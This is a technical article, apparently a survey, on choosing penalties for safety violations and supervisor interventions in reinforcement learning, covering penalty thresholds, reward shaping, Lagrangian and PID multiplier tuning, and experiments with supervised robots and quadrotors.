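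Suppose a designer knows only that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and γ is 0.9. In the worst case, R_doomed and R_leave are 1, while R_stay and V_worst are 0. The formula then gives a threshold of about 10 if failure takes at most 5 steps, 82 if up to 20, and 2,150 if up to 50. These figures are upper limits. A lower penalty may be enough, because the most rewarding route to failure may not be the slowest.

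Penalties above the threshold do no harm in this theory. The optimal policy never leaves the safe set, so it never incurs the penalty. As p grows, the values of safe states stay the same and only the values of doomed states keep falling.

Massiani and colleagues nevertheless expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice, because a huge one can discourage exploration or cause numerical problems. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) offers some support for this. A penalty weight near its theoretical bound led to fewer violations than a weight ten times smaller, and fewer total actions than a weight ten times larger.

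### A robot on a shelf

Massiani and colleagues give an example with an exact threshold. A robot moves along a shelf and loses reward at a rate of 1 until it reaches the far end. If it drives off the near end, it earns reward at a rate of 1 while it falls, then breaks and receives the penalty. The example is deliberately absurd, since the ordinary reward encourages the robot to fall.

In this continuous-time problem, a reward t seconds away is weighted by e^(−t/τ), so a larger τ makes the robot more far-sighted. If crossing the shelf takes 5 seconds and τ is 1 second, the formula gives thresholds of 4.4, 13.7 and 39 for falls lasting 1, 2 and 3 seconds.

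As τ increases, the threshold first drops and then rises. For a one-second fall, it is 27 when τ is 0.25 seconds, because such a short-sighted robot gives the crash little weight. It is 4.4 when τ is 1 second and 5.0 when τ is 5 seconds. A far-sighted robot gives the crash more weight, but it also counts the full loss from the five-second journey to the other end.

Massiani and colleagues conclude that if one doomed state leads to another, the designer should penalise the earlier one. An intervention penalty follows this advice as closely as possible, because it applies to the action that leaves the safe set. Consider a supervisor that can recognise such actions but has no power to block them. In the example with rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the agent's total future reward can't exceed 10, so an immediate penalty just above 10 is enough even if failure takes 50 steps. The threshold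 for a penalty at the point of failure was 2,150. (This comparison is not from the paper.)

### How the ordinary reward changes the threshold

A second example from Massiani and colleagues shows how much the threshold depends on the task reward. A simplified satellite has to stay between radius 1, where it crashes, and radius 15, where it loses radio contact. Its thruster pushes it towards or away from the planet. The target is an equilibrium at radius 10, and the discount factor is 0.6 per one-second step.

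| Ordinary reward | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 1 at the equilibrium, 0 elsewhere | any positive amount |
| 1 whenever the radius is between 9 and 11 | 111 |
| −1 at high speed, plus a cost for thrust | 136 |

The satellite can earn the first reward only by staying safe. It can earn the second while passing through the right radius at a speed that makes failure unavoidable. The third subtracts points for high speed and thrust even when the satellite is safe, which can make an early failure look preferable. The second and third rewards never exceed a few points per step, yet both require a penalty of more than 100. A designer who has trouble finding a large enough penalty may therefore do better to correct the task reward.

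Extra terms in the learning algorithm can have the same effect. Massiani and colleagues show that if the ordinary reward is zero everywhere, any positive penalty is enough. In *Learning on Safe Value Functions*, a student project that uses the theory to train a safety supervisor with SAC, Tseng (2021) finds that this no longer holds once the algorithm adds an entropy bonus. The agent can collect that bonus on the way to failure, so the penalty has to outweigh it. If the bonus is worth 0.1 per step, γ is 0.9 and failure takes ten steps, Tseng's formula gives a threshold of about 1.4.

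### Potential-based shaping

Designers often add rewards to guide an agent, a practice called *reward shaping*. There is a well-known form of shaping that never changes which policy is best, so it may seem a natural way to add a penalty safely. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, prove the result for extra rewards of the form:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The designer assigns every state a number Φ, called its *potential*. The agent receives the difference in potential between the new state s′ and the old state s.

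*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the paper, illustrates the idea with a bicycle that has to move right to reach a goal. Each step has a reward of −1. If the designer adds 3 for every step to the right, a step right gives a reward of 2 and a step back gives −1. The cyclist can then go back and forth for ever, and gains 1 on each round trip. With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the road, a step right still adds 3 but a step back subtracts 3, so the added rewards cancel over a round trip.

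The theorem holds because shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions stays the same. Without discounting, it also requires that every run ends and that the final state has a potential of zero.

A violation penalty deters the agent only if the agent never gets the lost points back, so potential-based shaping can't provide one. Suppose the designer gives the forbidden shortcut a potential of −10. Without discounting, the agent loses 10 points when it enters the shortcut and regains them when it leaves, so the shortcut is as attractive as before. If the violation ends the run, the final potential is zero, as it is for a successful run, so the total shaping reward is again the same for both. A penalty that the agent never recovers can change the optimal policy, which is its purpose here.

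An intervention penalty isn't potential-based either. Requests of +1 and −0.95 take the braking car from the same state to the same next state, so a potential-based term would be the same for both, but the penalty applies only to the +1 request. The penalty still leaves the best return unchanged when the supervisor is always on.

This doesn't contradict Ng and colleagues. They prove that any other form of added reward may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. With a supervisor, the designer does know more, namely that every penalised request has exactly the same effect as some unpenalised one. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) later worked out all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a particular task.

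### Where no finite penalty is enough

The threshold of Massiani and colleagues requires a policy that avoids failure with certainty, but in many real problems every useful action carries some risk. Suppose, in another invented example, that an agent chooses a speed v between 0 and 1, earns v, and has an accident with probability v². With a penalty p of at least 1, its expected return is v − pv², which is highest at v = 1/(2p). A penalty of 10 leads to a speed of 0.05 and an accident risk of 0.25%. A penalty of 100 reduces the risk to 0.0025%. No finite penalty reduces the risk to zero, although the agent could avoid it by standing still.

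The outcome is different if the agent can't make the risk arbitrarily small. Say a delivery is worth 10 and every route has a 1% chance of an accident. With a penalty of p, the expected return is 9.9 − 0.01p, so the agent makes the delivery if p is below 990 and stays at home if p is above it. If it can't stay at home, no penalty can remove the risk.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, therefore define a safe policy as one with the lowest achievable probability of ending in an unsafe state, which need not be zero. They give a formula for a penalty large enough to produce such a policy in undiscounted problems where every run eventually ends:

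penalty = (highest reward − lowest reward) × D / C

The reward for an unsafe state must be lower than both the negative of this amount and the lowest ordinary reward. D, the *diameter*, is the largest expected number of steps before a run ends. C, the *controllability*, is the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the probability of ending safely. C is 1 in a deterministic problem and approaches 0 as the outcome depends more on chance.

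The formula has the same structure as the partial-detection rule. The numerator is an upper bound on what the agent can gain by taking risks, and the denominator is a probability. In the simplest example, one action leads to the unsafe state in one step, the other leads to the goal in two, and each step gives a reward of −1, so the penalty must exceed 2. If each action has the opposite effect a quarter of the time, C falls from 1 to 0.5, which doubles the required penalty for a given diameter.

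Nangue Tasse and colleagues also state that any smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe, whatever the task rewards. This is too strong, because if the safest route also earns the most, the agent will take it without any penalty. The formula is better understood as giving a penalty that is large enough even for the least favourable task.

A finite penalty can also fail when nothing is random. For example, a system might drift away from a balance point, with a motor just strong enough to hold it at a distance of 1. Beyond that distance, failure is unavoidable, but the closer the system is to 1, the more slowly it drifts. If the agent earns reward beyond the limit and none within it, it can cross by a tiny amount and postpone failure for so long that discounting makes any fixed penalty negligible. Massiani and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring a maximum time to failure. They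 note that models with smooth dynamics often violate this condition, although real systems may not. Penalising the crossing itself would avoid the problem, because the penalty would not depend on how long failure takes.

A penalty also cannot reliably enforce a small permitted risk. Massiani and colleagues give an example in which the agent can stay safe for no reward or fail for a reward of 1, and the best policy within the permitted risk is to fail with a probability of 10%. The optimal policy always fails if the penalty is below 10 and never fails if it is above 10. At exactly 10, both actions have the same value, so every probability of failing from 0 to 100% is equally good, and the penalty does not single out the 10% that the designer wants.

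*The Weakest Link* (2026), which trains language models under a worst-case cost limit, suggests a way to tell whether a constraint is achievable. If the best return settles at a finite value as the penalty grows without limit, the optimal policy in the limit violates the constraint with probability zero. If no policy can meet the constraint, every policy's return goes to minus infinity. In the examples above, the agent that chooses its speed passes this test because its best return approaches zero, while the agent that has to make a delivery fails it.

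## What happens when the penalty is too small or too large?

If the supervisor is always on and the policy can keep its requests within the limit, any positive penalty is large enough in theory. But an agent that explores by adding random noise will make some requests that exceed the limit wherever it aims, so the size of the penalty affects how far from the limit it should aim.

### A noisy agent next to a limit

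In an invented task, an action earns its own value, so 0.6 earns 0.6, and the supervisor replaces any action above 1 with 1. The agent's requested actions follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2. The agent can shift the mean but can't reduce the spread. Without a penalty, a higher mean is always slightly better because fewer requests fall short of 1, so nothing stops the mean from rising.

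With a constant penalty c per intervention, the agent maximises

E[min(a, 1)] − c × P(a > 1)

Here a is the request, E an average and P a probability. Raising the mean a little earns more on every request below 1, but it also pushes some requests over the limit. At the best mean, the two effects balance:

P(a < 1) = c × (density of requests at 1)

Solving this equation, and the matching ones for distance penalties, gives these results:

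| Penalty | Best mean | Steps with an intervention | Average ordinary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 0.1 | 1.31 | 94% | 0.995 |
| Constant, 1 | 0.75 | 10% | 0.737 |
| Constant, 10 | 0.51 | 0.7% | 0.510 |
| Distance, weight 1 | 1.00 | 50% | 0.920 |
| Squared distance, weight 1 | 1.11 | 71% | 0.963 |

A constant penalty of 0.1 gives the agent almost no incentive to avoid interventions. It earns 0.901 per step after penalties at the best mean and 0.900 if it requests extremely high values. A penalty of 10 nearly eliminates interventions, but the agent gives up about half of the attainable reward to keep its noise away from the limit.

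Distance penalties behave differently because a small overstep incurs only a small penalty. If the penalty is the plain distance times a weight w, raising the mean request slightly increases the reward on requests below the limit and reduces it by w times as much on requests above it. The agent therefore settles at an intervention rate of 1/(1 + w), whatever the noise. A weight of 9 gives a rate of 10%. A squared-distance penalty shrinks faster near the limit, so it needs a weight of about 48 to reach the same rate.

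Under a constant penalty, the best mean depends a good deal on the noise. With a penalty of 1, reducing the standard deviation from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the best mean from 0.75 to 0.83. As the noise shrinks to nothing, the best mean approaches 1 for any positive penalty, as the theory predicts. But if a designer trains the agent with noise and then switches it off, the agent keeps the margin it learned. After training with a penalty of 10, it would still send 0.51.

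The supervisor's cap also makes squared penalties look better than they are elsewhere. *CSPO* (2026) notes that smooth penalties typically match a hard constraint exactly only as their weight goes to infinity. If nothing capped the action, so that an action of 1.5 earned 1.5 before the penalty, an agent without noise would always exceed the limit of 1. With a penalty weight of w, it would request 1 + 1/(2w), which is 1.5 for a weight of 1 and 1.05 for a weight of 10.

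*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) includes a small test of penalty weights on a grid world with a cost constraint. Agents with a weight of 0.001 behaved much like agents with no penalty. Weights of 1, 5 and 10 all worked well, so the range of workable weights was wide. Markgraf and colleagues found much narrower ranges on some of their tasks.

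### When failing early is the better deal

Training programs often end an episode at a violation. If the ordinary reward is negative, this can make failure attractive. Suppose the agent loses 1 point per step for 200 steps, with a discount factor of 0.99. Carrying on to the end costs

(1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 86.6

If a violation ends the episode and carries a penalty of 50, the agent's best policy is to commit the violation on the first step. Continuing becomes the better choice only when the penalty exceeds 86.6. With the penalty at 50, more training would make the agent crash more reliably, though a designer who sees it crash may conclude that it hasn't been trained enough.

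One remedy is to reward the agent for each step it survives, as Hamilton and colleagues did in their pendulum task. Yin and colleagues include both a survival term and an early-termination penalty in the reward for their learned filter.

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases the size of the penalty on the discount factor, γ. It trains a safety filter with a reward of 1 for each step inside the estimated safe set and −1/(1 − γ) for leaving it, which ends the episode. With γ at 0.99, the penalty is −100, which would be enough by itself in the 200-step example. Leaving also forfeits the rewards for later steps, so the filter gains nothing by ending an episode early.

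### What a very large penalty does to learning

Massiani and colleagues warn that an enormous penalty can cause exploration and numerical problems. *CSPO* adds that large penalty coefficients can make policy updates noisier and the policy too conservative.

In the Gaussian example, the extra noise comes from rare interventions. With a penalty of 10, the supervisor intervenes on about one step in 140 at the best mean, which raises the variance of the reward from about 0.04 to 0.68. A random batch of 100 steps has a 49% chance of containing no intervention, and so no signal for the agent to be more cautious. Any other batch has an average penalty of at least 0.1 per step, above the true average of 0.07.

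A critic typically learns by reducing its squared errors, which makes the imbalance worse. Missing one penalty of 10 adds as much to the total squared error as 2,500 errors of 0.2. Training therefore mostly reduces the errors on rare penalties, and the critic may learn little about which admissible action is best. This calculation uses an invented task, however, and neither *CSPO* nor Massiani and colleagues support their warnings on this point with a measured critic error.

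Researchers have measured agents that stop doing anything useful. In *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared their algorithm, FCPO, with several others on simulated robots. One of the other algorithms, P3O, adds a penalty to PPO's objective for exceeding a cost limit. The limit was an average cost of 25 per episode, and none of the robots had a supervisor.

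| Task | P3O: reward | P3O: cost | FCPO: reward | FCPO: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, circle | 56.06 | 0.97 | 96.18 | 13.70 |
| Point robot, goal | 0.82 | 27.94 | 21.28 | 29.80 |
| Car, goal | −0.10 | 15.74 | 23.95 | 31.36 |
| Swimmer | 21.13 | 42.92 | 147.43 | 19.38 |

On the circle task, P3O was too cautious. It used less than 4% of the permitted cost and earned 58% of FCPO's reward. On the two goal tasks it earned almost nothing, so its policies were close to inactive. Even so, the point robot's average cost was above the limit. That cost varied widely between episodes, with a standard deviation of 95, as might happen if the robot usually did nothing but sometimes got stuck in a hazardous area.

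Sun and colleagues also report that P3O's actions varied much less than FCPO's in the swimmer task, which they interpret as excessive caution. But P3O had the highest cost of the five algorithms they compared, so the low variation fits better with an agent that stopped exploring before it found a policy that was either safe or rewarding.

Sun and colleagues attribute P3O's failure to a penalty coefficient that is hard to tune, but they do not report its results at different coefficients. P3O also lacks other parts of FCPO that stabilise learning, so comparing the two doesn't show how much of the failure came from the size of the penalty. The cause is similarly uncertain for Li and colleagues' cautious suspension agent, which lost the comfort agent's gain in exchange for its caution.

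### Searching for a weight by hand

A designer can train agents with many different penalty weights and keep the best, but the number of agents needed grows quickly with the number of rules. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tried seven values for each penalty weight, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. With three behavioural rules, that required training 343 agents for three million steps each. None of the agents both obeyed the rules and performed the task well.

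A penalty weight that works on one task may be too large for another. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested fixed weights from 0.3 to 1,000 on five tasks. The return stayed above 75% of the unpenalised return up to a weight of 1 for a dark-room navigation task, 10 for a car and a running robot, and 30 for a point robot and a four-legged one.

The right penalty weight can also change during training. In the Gaussian example, the constant penalty needed to keep interventions at 10% is about 1.03 when the standard deviation is 0.2, and half that when it is 0.1. A fixed penalty can't keep the intervention rate steady if the agent explores less as it learns.

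### The Lagrange multiplier

Automatic tuning starts by replacing the weight with a budget. The designer no longer says how much an intervention should cost, only how many are acceptable:

maximise J(π) subject to D(π) ≤ d

J is the ordinary return, D the total discrepancy or number of interventions, and d the budget. The *Lagrangian* turns this into a penalised problem:

J(π) − λ (D(π) − d)

The *Lagrange multiplier* λ acts as the penalty weight. After each round of training, the algorithm compares the measured D with the budget and updates the multiplier:

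λ_new = max(0, λ + η (D − d))

The multiplier rises when the agent exceeds its budget and falls when the agent is under it, and the step size η sets how fast the multiplier changes. In the literature, D usually measures actual violations and the agent has no supervisor, but the arithmetic is the same.

Suppose the budget is 5 interventions per episode, η is 0.02 and λ starts at 0. The third column of this table shows the ordinary update, and the last shows a variant that adds 0.02 × (D − d) for the latest round. For simplicity, suppose also that the agent improves at the same rate in both.

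| Round | Interventions per episode | Multiplier, ordinary update | Multiplier, with the extra term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 25 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

Under the ordinary update, the multiplier λ keeps rising in the second round although interventions have nearly halved. By the time the agent meets its budget, λ is at its peak and the agent is still becoming more cautious. The multiplier then falls slowly, because the agent can be at most 5 interventions under budget. Even with no interventions, λ would take 12 rounds to fall from 1.2 to 0. Once the penalty is weak enough, the agent starts overstepping again and the cycle repeats.

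Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain the cycle in terms of control engineering. The ordinary update is an *integral* controller, which reacts to the accumulated error. In one of their simulated tasks, the cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart. They add a *proportional* term, which reacts to the present error, and a *derivative* term, which reacts to its rate of change. In their experiments, PID control damped the oscillations and greatly reduced violations. The last column of the table adds only the proportional term. With it, the multiplier stops rising a round earlier and falls in the round when the agent meets its budget.

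*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why calculating the best multiplier directly in every round fails. For a fixed policy, that multiplier is zero if the cost is under budget and the largest permitted value if it is over, so the penalty would switch abruptly between the two. Adding a quadratic term smooths the switch, but the penalty still starts only after the average cost has exceeded the budget, and it lags further if cost estimates arrive late. The paper proposes a smooth response that can begin while the agent is still within budget.

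*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) continually estimates the disturbances that push the cost off target and adjusts the multiplier to compensate. It treats the ordinary and PID updates as special cases of its method and reports less oscillation, though so far only in simulation.

The designer still has to choose settings. *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for the widely used software library OmniSafe, warns that a large starting multiplier or step size may lead to low reward, while a small one may allow violations.

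### A penalty that can only rise

A designer who wants no violations would naturally set the budget d to zero, but this makes learning harder. D − d can then never be negative, so the multiplier can never fall. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) lowered the cost limit on a set of robot benchmarks from the usual 25 to 0. Lagrangian methods then failed to earn a reasonable reward, which the paper attributes to unstable training.

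After each policy update, Tseng's algorithm samples stored experience, measures the share of steps that ended in failure, and raises the penalty for failure, p, in proportion. If 5 of 100 sampled steps were failures and the step size is 1, p rises by 0.05. The penalty stops growing when the sample contains no failures. But because the stored experience includes past attempts, old failures can keep raising the penalty after the agent has stopped failing.

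Training has two stages. In the first, the ordinary reward is zero and the agent learns only to avoid failure. Its critic then serves as the supervisor, and an action counts as admissible if the critic's estimate of its value is positive. In the second stage, the agent learns a new task with this supervisor in place, starting from the networks it has already trained. If no action is admissible, the algorithm records an imaginary step to the nearest failure state instead of executing an action.

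Tseng compared this with an agent that learned the second task from scratch, without a supervisor. One task was to move a hovering spacecraft to a target height without hitting the ground. The other was to move a cart to a target position while balancing a pole on it.

| Task | Runs | Failure rate with the learned supervisor | Failure rate from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hovering spacecraft | 50 | 0.0000 | 0.0008 |
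| Cart and pole | 10 | 0.0312 | 0.6996 |

The report describes the cart's failure rate as 33 times lower, but its figures give a factor of about 22. The supervised agent also learned both tasks faster than the agent trained from scratch. It ended at the same level on the spacecraft and did better on the cart.

Both agents used the tuned penalty, so the experiment compares having a learned supervisor with having none, but doesn't test whether tuning beats a fixed penalty. The failure rates cover only the second stage, so they exclude the first-stage failures used to train the supervisor. The imaginary steps would also be hard to reproduce on a real spacecraft, because the algorithm can't pause and reset it mid-flight.

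The supervisor failed on the cart when the agent accelerated to the right, into situations it had rarely or never visited in the first stage. The supervisor had little chance to learn about these situations because nothing in that stage rewarded the agent for moving towards the later target.

### Fixed against adaptive penalties

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) made the largest direct comparison in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. In the paper's expanded version, they trained PPO agents on eight simulated robot tasks with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10. They used the results to estimate the best fixed multiplier for each of two cost limits per task, then compared it with the ordinary update and with PID control, using ten runs for each setting. The study took 2,480 runs and about 57,000 processor core-hours.

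The best method differed between tasks, and sometimes between the two cost limits on the same task. On one goal-reaching task with a limit of 25, none of the three methods kept the average cost within the limit. The fixed multiplier could also keep the cost much further below the limit than necessary. On a circle task with the same limit, it led to an average cost of only 4.75.

An earlier version of the study, on four tasks, was more favourable to tuning. The ordinary update matched the best fixed multiplier on two tasks and beat it on the other two. Spoor and colleagues attribute this to the very different courses training took. Part of the reason may be that the multiplier started at 0.001 in that version, so the agent could begin to learn the task with almost no penalty. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, the adaptive multiplier instead peaked within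 about ten episodes, at a quarter to a half of its permitted maximum, and then slowly declined.

The PID results are harder to interpret, because Spoor and colleagues tested a single setting with the derivative term switched off. Sun and colleagues also tested a PID method, which kept the average cost under the limit on only three of their eight tasks, while their own method, FCPO, did so on six. FCPO combines a fixed penalty factor with multipliers that adapt, and raising the factor from 5 to 40 changed its results little. If the multipliers compensate for a poorly chosen factor, as Sun and colleagues argue, the designer doesn't have to tune it as carefully.

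These methods guarantee very little during training. The proofs that the ordinary update converges assume that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, and Stooke and colleagues point out that the agent may go through many policies that break the constraint before the penalty takes full effect. The constraint also applies to an average, and Spoor and colleagues found so much variation that a method could satisfy the limit on average while individual runs broke it. They ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than they need.

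According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) checks the predicted cost of each policy update and shrinks or projects the update if the cost would be too high. This keeps every new policy within the cost limit, up to a bounded error, if the cost estimates are reliable. However, Stooke and colleagues note that simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better in an earlier benchmark comparison.

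A lagging multiplier matters less if a supervisor blocks inadmissible actions and the budget applies to its interventions. The lag then causes extra interventions, but not the harm that those interventions prevent. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) uses a similar arrangement on physical robots. Its multiplier sets the weight on imitating recorded behaviour that includes corrections. Early in training, the agent differed greatly from that behaviour and the multiplier quickly rose above 1, so imitation dominated. As the difference shrank, the multiplier settled at around 0.3 and the task reward had more influence than imitation.

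## How do the trained agents behave with the supervisor on, and with it off?

A supervisor with a correct model prevents violations however bad the agent's policy is, so an absence of violations with the supervisor on is no evidence that the policy is safe. Judging a trained agent takes three measures. The *task return* is the reward the agent earns before any penalties. The *intervention rate* is the share of steps on which the supervisor replaces the agent's requested action. The *unsupervised violation rate* is the share of episodes in which the agent breaks a constraint with the supervisor off. Researchers often report only the first two, as Markgraf and colleagues did.

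### A pendulum and a quadrotor

Krasowski and colleagues trained agents to balance a pendulum and to hold a simulated quadrotor at a fixed point despite random disturbances. They computed one safe set for each task and used it in every supervisor, so the supervisors differed only in how they restricted the agent. The learning algorithms were TD3, SAC, PPO with continuous actions, PPO with discrete actions, and a deep Q-network, which estimates a value for each action on a fixed list. Differences between the methods were clearer on the quadrotor, which has six state variables and two controls, than on the pendulum.

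All the supervisors prevented violations, as the theory predicts. Without a penalty, the agents earned the most on average and had the lowest intervention rate when the supervisor replaced refused actions with random admissible ones. With projection and masking, they earned less and had higher intervention rates, but the rate for masking is calculated differently, from how much the set of admissible actions had shrunk.

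Krasowski and colleagues then added a constant penalty for each intervention. The next table gives results for eleven of the quadrotor combinations, from 30 test episodes run after training with the supervisor on. Rewards closer to zero are better.

| Algorithm and supervisor | Reward, no penalty | Reward, penalty | Interventions, no penalty | Interventions, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO continuous, random replacement | −0.39 | −0.28 | 23% | 10% |
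| PPO continuous, fail-safe replacement | −0.27 | −0.31 | 27% | 8% |
| PPO continuous, projection | −0.31 | −0.33 | 47% | 44% |
| PPO discrete, random replacement | −0.13 | −0.11 | 2% | 0% |
| PPO discrete, fail-safe replacement | −0.34 | −0.19 | 41% | 1% |
| PPO discrete, projection | −0.34 | −0.24 | 46% | 2% |
| TD3, random replacement | −0.19 | −0.21 | 12% | 13% |
| TD3, fail-safe replacement | −0.26 | −0.20 | 5% | 5% |
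| TD3, projection | −0.25 | −0.22 | 26% | 26% |
| SAC, random replacement | −0.15 | −0.15 | 5% | 5% |
| SAC, projection | −0.20 | −0.19 | 52% | 49% |

The penalty raised the reward in seven of the eleven cases, lowered it in three and made no difference in one. Many of these changes are small compared with the variation in the results, which for PPO is often around 0.1. The penalty had a clearer effect on interventions with PPO, reducing them in all six cases, twice from over 40% to 2% or less, but it hardly changed them with TD3 and SAC.

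The constant penalty may explain this difference. It leaves the critic's value estimates flat beyond the limit, so TD3 and SAC have no slope to follow there. PPO compares the results of sampled actions, some of which are not penalised. Krasowski and colleagues did not test this explanation, and a distance penalty might have worked better for TD3 and SAC.

The type of supervisor also affects the intervention rate. With SAC and a penalty, the supervisor intervened on 49% of steps under projection and 5% under random replacement, although the rewards were similar. Krasowski and colleagues observed that projection often leaves the system in a state with few admissible actions. Several inadmissible requests in a row quickly reduce the number of admissible actions, so the next request is more likely to be inadmissible too. They suggest projecting to a point inside the limit, by a margin that the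 agent could learn. Until someone compares policies under the same supervisor, a lower intervention rate may be due to the type of supervisor instead of a better policy.

Some PPO agents learned from the executed action instead of the one they requested. After training, the supervisor overrode the continuous version on 86% of steps under random replacement, and the discrete version on 82%. With the supervisor on, these agents violated no constraints, and neither did the discrete PPO agent whose intervention rate rounded to zero. The violation count with the supervisor on therefore doesn't show whether an agent has learned the limits or almost nothing about them.

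Krasowski and colleagues also trained agents without a supervisor. In the deployment test, continuous PPO had a reward of −0.86 and a violation rate of 94%, and TD3 had −0.90 and 95%. But discrete PPO had a reward of −0.11 and no violations, which equals the best supervised result in the table. An average over the unsupervised agents combines one good controller with some that failed completely, so beating that average is a weak test. The TD3 result is puzzling because unsupervised TD3 had converged faster in training than the other unsupervised agents.

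These agents trained without a supervisor and experienced the consequences of their mistakes, so their behaviour does not show how an agent trained with a supervisor would act without it. For agents that trained with a supervisor, Krasowski and colleagues report the task return and the intervention rate, but not the violation rate with the supervisor off.

### Adding the supervisor after training

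Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues studied the common practice of training an agent without a supervisor and adding one only at deployment. Because the agent has never had to allow for corrections, it may push towards a limit while the supervisor pushes back. The command sent to the machine then jumps rapidly back and forth, a fault called *chattering*.

Three changes to training were tested in simulation and on a Crazyflie 2.0, a hand-sized quadrotor. The first uses the supervisor from the start of training, the second penalises the agent for the supervisor's corrections, and the third starts each episode in a state from which the supervisor can keep the system safe. Training with the supervisor prevented violations during training and improved performance, because the agent could adapt to the supervisor. In *FAITH*, too, agents did worse when the supervisor was added only after training.

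This is good evidence for training with the supervisor on if it will stay on afterwards. But an agent that adapts to its supervisor doesn't necessarily become safer without it. The agent may learn to avoid corrections, but it may also learn to rely on them, for example by approaching a limit at full speed because the supervisor always brakes in time. A penalty discourages this reliance if it outweighs the time the agent saves.

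### A supervisor that learns alongside the agent

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* applies an intervention penalty in a harder setting, where the designer has no model of the machine. Its algorithm, Dyna-SAuR, learns a model, a supervisor and a control policy in turn, then repeats the cycle.

The model consists of seven neural networks that predict the next state, and they tend to disagree where they haven't been trained on enough data. The supervisor trains entirely inside this model and treats a step into a region of disagreement as a failure, just like a fall or a crash. It therefore keeps the agent where the networks agree. As the agent collects data near the edge of the region of agreement, that region grows and the next supervisor can allow more actions.

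For each state, the supervisor draws a straight boundary through the space of actions and accepts everything on one side:

w · a ≥ b

If the agent controls a single action a between −1 and 1, such as a push on a cart, the rule might be a ≥ 0.5. When the agent requests 0.2, the supervisor executes 0.5, the closest admissible action, and the agent loses the distance between the two, 0.3, from its reward. The control policy learns from the requested action and the penalised reward, while the model learns from the executed action, because that is what moved the cart.

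The paper tests Dyna-SAuR on two simulated tasks, with ten runs each. In the first, a cart must move quickly to a goal near the end of its track without dropping the pole it carries. In the second, a two-legged robot must walk without falling, leaning too far or jumping too high. The comparison methods are PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, an earlier method that learns a supervisor by trial and error, and a model-based agent with no safety mechanism.

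Dyna-SAuR had at least a hundred times fewer failures than any of the methods it was compared with, and none of its runs on the cart task had more than one. Of the three safe methods, it earned the highest return on the cart task and about the same return as Lagrangian PPO on the walking robot. The agent with no safety mechanism earned a higher return on both tasks.

The failure counts exclude any failures during the collection of the data that Dyna-SAuR needs before it starts. A stabilising controller with random actions mixed in collected this data without safety constraints, over 30,000 steps for the cart task and four million for the walking task. The comparison is still reasonably even, because the other methods had the same amount of experience before the count began. But on a real robot, someone would have to collect this data first, and the robot could fall in the process.

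The paper keeps the intervention penalty in place in every experiment. It varies how the supervisor describes its boundary, the starting states for the supervisor's training, and the supervisor's discount factor, and drops the term that discourages needless restrictions. The low failure count is therefore a result for the whole system and doesn't show how much the penalty contributed. The final policy also runs with the supervisor on, so the experiments don't show whether the agent has learned to stay safe unaided.

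### Training for the supervisor's removal

A supervisor may be available only during training, for instance because it needs more computing power than the finished machine will have. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* addresses this case with an algorithm called SAILR. SAILR requires a *backup policy* that keeps the system safe with high probability from the starting state. The backup policy doesn't have to perform the task well, so for a walking robot it could be a controller that makes the robot stand still.

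One round of training runs as follows.

1. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, PPO in the experiments, supplies a policy.
2. For each action the policy requests, the supervisor estimates the risk of eventual failure if the machine carries it out. It compares this with the risk if the backup policy acts instead. The difference is the action's *advantage*, which here measures added risk, so a high value is bad.
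3. If the requested action adds too much risk, the backup policy takes over and steers the system to safety.
4. SAILR rewrites the record so that, for the policy, the run ends at the intervention with a reward of −1.
5. PPO trains on the rewritten record. The supervisor can use the original record to improve its risk estimates.

The comparison in the second step makes this test relative. Suppose the estimated risk is 3% for the requested action and 1% for the backup. The request adds two percentage points of risk, so the supervisor may refuse it. If both risks were 40%, a supervisor with a fixed threshold of 5% would refuse both actions, while SAILR's supervisor would accept the request because the backup is no safer.

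The rewritten record describes a *surrogate* problem. Ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, so an intervention lowers the policy's return mainly by removing later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, a policy that earns 0.5 per step can expect about 50 in discounted future reward, and an intervention removes all of it.

The policy is also never trained on the supervisor's intervention after an inadmissible request, so it doesn't learn to rely on the supervisor and may therefore work without one.

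### The guarantee, and how much it promises

SAILR comes with a guarantee for the policy after the supervisor has gone. Suppose the policy's return in the surrogate problem is within ε of the best possible. If the intervention rule meets certain conditions, then in the real problem, with no supervisor:

failure probability of the policy ≤ failure probability of the backup + ε

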